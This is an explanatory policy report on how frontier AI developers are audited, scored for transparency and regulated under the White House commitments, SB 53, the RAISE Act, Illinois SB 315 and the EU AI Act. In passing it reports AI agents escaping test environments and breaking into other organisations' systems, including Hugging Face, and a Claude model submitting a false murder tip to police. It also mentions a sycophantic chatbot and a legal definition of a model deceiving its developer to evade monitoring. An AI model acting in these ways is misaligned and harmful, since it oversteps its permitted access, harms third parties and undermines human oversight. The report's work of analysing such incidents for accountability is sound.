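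METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. That much labor costs very little compared with building a leading model, although Anthropic's staff also had to give up some of their time. Delay is a more serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a six-month audit of the first could have delayed its release until well after the second was due. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work at the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would then not have to start again with each model.

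### Auditors who need the developer's goodwill

METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, but it still depends on developers. METR says on its website that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have provided access to their models and tokens for using them. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can effectively veto scrutiny, so the pressure to avoid unflattering findings remains even without payment. METR's willingness to dispute Anthropic's public account is encouraging, but outsiders cannot see the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make.

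Evaluators also have ties to each other and to wider movements. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some have been attacked for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such ties may affect which risks an evaluator looks for, though they do not make its findings wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. The embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend would cover the alignment of models and the monitoring and security of a developer's internal agents, so they would probably not detect a biased hiring tool.

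Researchers who test products without an invitation are more independent, but Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that they lack legal protection and an established way to report what they find. Many therefore keep quiet, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to punish good-faith research and to pay rewards for discovering flaws. They also propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected company.

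Formal audits need a more permanent institution. Mökander and colleagues list five possibilities, each with a precedent in another field:

| Who audits | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm that the developer chooses and pays | Accounting firms | It needs to please the developer to keep its business |
| A government agency | The US Food and Drug Administration | It may be slow, and other countries may not accept its judgement |
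| An industry body that lives on members' fees | The British Safety Council | Its members have a common interest in lenient audits |
| A non-profit with grants and donations | The Rainforest Alliance | It depends on its donors, and on developers for access |
| An international organisation | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Governments must first agree to create and fund it |

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should audit developers, but they encourage developers to set up and fund an independent industry body. This would be better than letting each company hire its own auditor, but the companies would still control the funding. A stronger option would be to charge developers a compulsory fee and have a public body choose the auditors. Developers would then pay for the audits without being able to reward a lenient auditor with more work.

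Anderljung and colleagues add that several teams could compete to find dangerous behaviour in the same model, with better pay for those that succeed. This would give the teams a good reason to search hard, but also a reason to exaggerate minor faults. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra demands, would help because other scientists could judge the auditors as well as the developer.

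## How much do developers disclose?

Auditors spend much of their time finding out what the developer already knows and could publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much of this information companies release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) gave each of ten companies a score out of 100, and the team has repeated the scoring twice since then.

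### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Each point in the index depends on an indicator, which is a question that the researchers answer with yes or no. The questions fall into three groups:

| Group | Questions in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | How much data did the developer use? How does it pay the people who produce data? |
| The model itself | 30 | How large is the model? Which risks did the developer test for? |
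| Use after release | 36 | How much do people use the model? How does the developer enforce its rules? |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the latest edition worked:

1. The researchers asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about their most important model. Seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, and left out the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA.
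2. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.
3. The team sent every company its scores and invited a reply. Companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers each, which raised their totals by almost ten points on average.
4. The researchers added up the points, giving every question the same weight.

One question is about contamination, the leak of test questions into the training data. To earn the point, a company must state, for every test of ability whose results it publishes, how much of the test overlapped with the training data and how it measured the overlap. In the sample answer, the overlap for the programming test HumanEval is 1.6 per cent.

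Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI on what it disclosed about its model o3. OpenAI earned a point for publishing test results, such as 71 per cent on a set of software-engineering tasks. It gave no figures for the overlap between its training data and the test data, so it scored zero on that question, as did every other company assessed.

The companies' scores differ on other questions. OpenAI also scored zero on disclosing the size of its training data, while IBM earned the point by stating that it had trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

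A company can also earn points for disclosing that it does not do something. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM received five points for stating that it had trained on no customer data and had acquired no new data from human workers. These answers are useful, but a company with simpler methods has less to explain. IBM's points also do not show that Granite is safer than o3, because the researchers score how completely a company answers, not how well it behaves.

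### Why the average rose and fell

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public sources | Companies wrote reports | Seven companies wrote reports and researchers compiled six |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
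| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 | 95 (IBM) |

These averages rose in 2024 and then fell, but much of that movement comes from changes in how the researchers measured transparency rather than in how much companies disclosed.

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies wrote reports for the researchers in which they could reveal new facts. They did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of that information earned points, a search of what was already public would have produced an average score of about 41 (the actual average of 58 minus 16.6), only four points higher than in 2023. The public learned more mostly because the researchers had asked companies for information. Gains varied greatly, from one point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli company.

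The fall in 2025 shrinks in a similar way when the comparison covers only the same companies:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The four scored for the first time in 2025 | – | 22 |

Scores for the nine returning companies fell by about six points, roughly a third of the overall drop. Most of the rest came from four newcomers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

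Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret because the questions became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The fall is also an average of very different changes. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16, while the other seven fell by almost 15 on average.

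Some companies may have scored low partly because their information was hard to find. The six companies whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25, compared with 54 for those that wrote their own. An AI agent that helped with the search found relevant material the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, though it also returned irrelevant material. Information that trained researchers overlook is unlikely to reach others who might need it, such as a pharmacy. But the six companies also seemed to publish less. They averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others, on six questions whose answers would have to be public, such as whether a company had released its model's weights.

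Participation is a simpler sign of decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which accounts for some of the difference, but the number of reports still halved, from 14 to seven.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the latest scores cover o3, Claude 4, Grok 3 and other models that their developers have since replaced.

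### Information that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of a real retreat comes from particular facts. Wan and colleagues found several that a company had published about its main model in 2024 but did not publish about the model it submitted in 2025:

| Company | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | The size of the training data, and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training | None of these figures |
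| OpenAI | The name of its computing provider, and an account of how staff and software detect misuse and penalise users | No provider, and much less about enforcement |
| Meta | The number and type of chips, and the kinds of harmful reply it tried to prevent, including unqualified medical advice | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips, and no comparable list of harmful replies |
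| Amazon | A promise to tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | No such policy for its Nova models, although its cloud service labels the stage each model has reached |

The earlier information is still public, but it describes older models. Mistral's 37-point fall is a different case, because the company went from a model with open weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025.

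Amazon's change would matter most to the imagined pharmacy, which needs notice before the model behind its chatbot changes so it can repeat its checks. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, also had no published policy on versions.

Wan and colleagues link these retreats to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, but IBM and Writer increased their disclosure in the same market.

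### What companies keep to themselves

| Subject | Average share of points in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies earned no points |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% | No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the total for the final training run |
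| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% | Four companies earned no points |
| Rules for users | 69% | Every company stated which uses it permits and prohibits |

The companies were most open about things that protect or promote their business. Rules for users help a company defend itself in court. Good test results help it sell the model, and 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do. Only four published risk test results when they released the model. Only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat their capability tests.

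Companies gave several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions with the same statement, that the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of the training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose details of their data.

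Some of these reasons are convincing, since a competitor could learn something from a model's design and the number of chips used to train it. But it would learn very little from the percentage of a public test that had leaked into the training data, and no company disclosed that either.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, so a company can evidently share this information and stay in business. IBM may have had less to lose than OpenAI or Google. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. It also sells to businesses, which have reason to ask about a model's risks because they take on some of them when they build products on it. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the model's creators gave both ethical and business reasons for their openness.

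Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee this kind of openness. IBM and AI21 Labs released their weights and averaged about 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also released theirs and averaged 30.

### From model cards to system cards

The index gathers scattered facts into one report, but most developers announce a model with a document they design themselves. The practice goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that would accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. For example, a buyer of face-recognition software could check whether it made more mistakes with darker-skinned women before deciding to use it.

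OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was much longer, at 60 pages, and focused on the dangers that OpenAI had looked for and the safeguards it had added. But in its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training method or data. Bommasani and colleagues objected that the risks that companies like OpenAI openly acknowledge are a reason for greater transparency.

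Later cards, including Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, have often followed the same pattern, with long accounts of safety tests and little about how the developer built the model. In the 2025 index, six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about their models.

### Cards that came late

Developers decide for themselves what goes into a system card and when to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. On 2 April it told *Fortune* that a report was forthcoming. A week later, Google had still not published the report, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Critics accused Google of breaking promises it made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

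Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Google's reply that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish a fuller report once the final version was ready. It later did so, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the delays in publishing both documents drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

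Google defended itself partly by calling the model a preview. That may affect what exactly it had promised, but it made little difference to the model's users, who by then included American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology also complained that the card lacked important results, such as whether testers could get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. He suspected that Google either had not finished testing or had decided to withhold results until the general release. Google's statement contradicts the first explanation, but outsiders had no results to check it against.

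Other developers had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. If developers have to report only on their most advanced models, they can avoid reporting on a new model by deciding that it does not qualify.

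xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. In Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, an adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, denied that it had done no safety testing. He said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI did publish a card in August. In the weeks between, users had already discovered that the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

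In these cases, customers and researchers had to begin using the models before they could read the test results, which would have been most useful beforehand. The cases do not show that any of the companies skipped its tests.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro models

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

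They had noticed the gap by accident. While testing an earlier model, GPT-5.2, they mistakenly ran a set of biology questions on the Pro version, which cost $6,000. The Pro version did noticeably better than they expected, and they could find no safety results from OpenAI to compare with their own.

After readers responded, Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post to say that the Pro versions were probably the ordinary model with software that runs it several times and picks the best answer, rather than separate models. The practice was also older than they had thought, since OpenAI had treated o3-pro the same way.

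One reader took OpenAI's reasoning to be that if it has shown a model is safe even when someone builds malicious software around it, OpenAI's own software should not make the model dangerous. This is sensible as long as the original tests allowed for the extra computing that OpenAI's software uses. But OpenAI has accepted that extra computing sometimes matters. It tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately for biological risk because the ordinary version was close to a danger threshold and more computing could improve its results.

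The corrected complaint is narrower but still reasonable. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI may have tested it privately. But OpenAI could have added a sentence to the system card explaining whether the results also applied to Pro, and why.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Supporters of disclosure hope that companies will behave better if they know others are watching. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence from outside the field of language models, including an analysis of an index that ranked technology companies on privacy and free expression. The analysis drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies.

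The other evidence is that companies improved their programs for guessing gender from photographs after researchers published the programs' errors. A second audit a year later also tested two companies that the first had not covered, and their systems still had large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. This makes it more likely that the publicity, and not just general progress in the technology, caused the improvement. But outsiders found and published those faults, whereas a company that writes its own report can leave out its worst ones.

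The transparency index has changed what some companies publish. In 2025, for example, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and some did so for the first time because of the index. It is less clear whether any of them improved their security, because a company can gain several points by explaining its existing practices more fully to the researchers.

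Someone also has to act on what is disclosed. Most of the adverse findings in the Belfer Center's study were public, but developers seldom responded publicly. Longer system cards would probably have made little difference.

### Writing for someone who has a decision to make

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first decide who a report is for and what decision it should help that person make. Both have spent decades working on companies' environmental and social reporting. They also have an interest in the subject through Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies. Wallace works there, and it is one of Allison-Hope's clients.

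Investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, and campaigners about effects on people's rights. No single document is likely to serve them all. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to investors, who would rather see companies explain where the main risks lie and who in management is responsible for them.

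They give Anthropic's reports on misuse as an example of useful disclosure. The September 2026 report described cases the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Governments, security teams and other developers can use such details to look for similar activity.

Different audiences need different information. The pharmacy's managers need to know how often the version they rent gives unsafe answers about drug interactions, and when that version will change. Knowing that a developer used 12 trillion tokens doesn't help them. A researcher checking the developer's test scores needs to know how much the test material overlaps with the training data. A customer needs a short instruction to mention any other medicines they take. The index gives each of its 100 questions equal weight, so a company could earn a high score without telling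 the pharmacy what its managers most need to know.

Allison-Hope and Wallace also borrow from financial reporting the rule that companies must disclose all material information. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. The two writers want reports to appear on a regular schedule and use the same methods and categories each year. Readers could then compare companies and notice when one dropped a figure, as AI21 Labs did with the size of its training data.

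But somebody has to choose the main readers. If a developer chooses investors, it could leave out a harm that affects few people and costs the company little, such as a chatbot accusing real people of crimes it made up. Those people would want to know how often this happens, but the developer has little commercial reason to write a report for them because they are neither investors nor customers.

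## What happens to a developer that falls short?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and NVIDIA, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangers, and have outsiders do the same
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
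3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards
5. help people recognise sound and images made by AI
6. publish their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the promises covered less than the list suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had made no promises about that model. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

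### Measuring a voluntary promise

The White House attached no penalty to the commitments and set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues tried to check whether companies had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers prizes for finding weaknesses, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

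The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights well but sensibly kept its methods private would look the same from outside as one that had done nothing.

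Developers faced no formal consequences for breaking a promise. Google, for example, drew criticism but no penalty for its late safety reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro. US consumer law forbids deceptive business claims, so a regulator could have tried to treat a broken promise as deception. But it would have had to show exactly what the company had promised, and Wang and colleagues found that the wording was often vague.

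### From promises to penalties

The companies had agreed to keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. In the United States, the first such law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

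SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

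New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a broader one.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
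| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same, plus the results of an annual outside audit | A summary of the training data |
| What they must tell officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documents on request |
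| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also goes beyond the White House commitments by requiring a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer breaks it, California's attorney general can sue. Making these promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted to drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could do so lawfully.

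New York's legislature first passed a stronger law that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to remove that ban. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York is still building the staff to enforce what remains of the RAISE Act. The office overseeing the law made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January.

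The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

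Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, as well as fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

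### Who escapes the fines

An American fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of €600 million. The American fines apply to each violation, so they could add up, but a single one is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs.

In California and Illinois, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model, but the clauses that set the main fines name only large developers. New York's law places no duties on firms that only build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it would not cover a pharmacy that builds its chatbot that way.

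The computing threshold may also exclude important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counts operations as SB 53 does, California did not require a transparency report for those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

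### SB 53's first year

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that because developers have most of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check what they say. The report found that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had been documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases.

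Current practice relies more on trusting developers than on checking them. The Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents. It also lists basic questions the state has yet to settle, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

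The biggest public test of incident reporting came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A staff analysis for the California Assembly found that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which helps explain how a break-in could fall outside the law. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, after lobbying by the technology industry described in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

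Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. Amendments also removed contractors from the new protections, a narrowing that Winshell (2025) criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

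The public also learns little about the incidents that developers do report. The reports are confidential, and the state's first summary, due on 1 January 2027, will combine them and leave out names. When reporting was voluntary, only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters (2025).

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to strengthen the rules, including mandatory outside verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due by 16 November (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 7 December legislators introduced new bills. One of them, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers may devote to using AI for AI research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

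### A model released without a safety report

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a model in February 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it in all three states and the European Union. It publishes nothing about the model's safety for three weeks.

The developer would breach SB 53 on the day it released the model, because the report is due by then. Calling the model a preview would not help if ordinary customers could use it, because the only exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, so if each of the three states counted one first violation, the fines could total $3 million, or 0.15 per cent of the developer's revenue.

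The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require a public safety report. The developer would have to publish a summary of its training data and have technical documents ready for the Commission. If it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it would also have agreed to give the Commission a safety report by the time of release. The developer might therefore publish nothing about safety for three weeks without breaching any obligation in Europe.

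The answer is less clear for a new version of an existing model. The American laws require another report only if the version is "substantially modified", and a large developer must describe in its own framework how it decides this. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety results. But if Pro was only the ordinary model run several times, OpenAI may not have needed to write a second report.

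Even a full report might not help the pharmacy, because the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk but can leave out how often the model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

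California's was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Whether the false tip fits |
|---|---|
| Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results | No, because it did not involve the weights |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the harm was far too small |
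| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results | Apparently not, because nobody reported an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | Probably not, because the tip misled the police and there is no public sign that it raised the risk of a catastrophe |

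Haiku would also have to count as a frontier model. It is one of Anthropic's small models, so it may fall below the computing threshold.

Based on the public facts, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the tip to California. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois after January, because their definitions match California's. A spam message to an American police force also does not seem to meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of essential services.

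The delay would not necessarily have violated the reporting deadline even if the incident had been reportable. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that notices later has a later deadline. Anthropic could still have breached SB 53 if it failed to carry out monitoring it had promised in its framework, but there is no public evidence of that.

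The police had good reason to want to know sooner. If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have become a murder suspect. Even then, it still would not have been a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same fault may do more damage next time.

### What Washington and Brussels may do next

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside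 companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws. For now, the federal government has to rely on other powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The cases may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

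### Suits by users and their families

An injured user cannot claim damages under the state safety laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their laws, and California leaves the fines to its attorney general, although whistleblowers there can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The pharmacy's customer would have to sue under older law on negligence or defective products, and show that the pharmacy or the developer should have made the chatbot safer or given a better warning, and that this failure caused the bleeding.

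Several families have made such claims after suicides. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims continue. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

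In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. That month, other users and families filed seven more suits, four of them over deaths. They accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic.

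The argument about earlier risk is probably OpenAI's best, because a family has to prove that the chatbot made a difference, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The argument about misuse is weaker, since a developer can easily foresee that some distressed teenagers will ignore the terms of use. Either side could cite the 100 referrals, OpenAI as evidence that it had built a safeguard, and the family as evidence that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation.

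A disclaimer can help protect a developer from a lawsuit even by someone who never used its product. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the chatbot's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken its answer as fact. The journalist had not believed the answer, and someone whose employer did believe one like it would have a stronger case.

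The new laws could affect these suits indirectly. SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place, and what a company publishes under it could become evidence of what the company knew. A separate California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, whose audits are "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability, as Moses notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, went much further. The bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would give developers a strong reason to publish, but people harmed by a developer's carelessness would lose their claim.

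Some campaigners want courts to act before anyone is harmed. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five leading developers under California's law on unfair business practices, asking the court to halt work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

### The case against heavier sanctions

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing one year's safety tests into a statute, but a weaker one against larger fines, since a law can punish a company severely for hiding its test results without prescribing the tests.

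Another objection is the cost of complying with several states' laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) warns of a growing patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. Following three sets of rules wastes some effort, but the three states' main requirements are nearly identical. States could reduce the duplication further by sharing reports, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a system that financial regulators already use.

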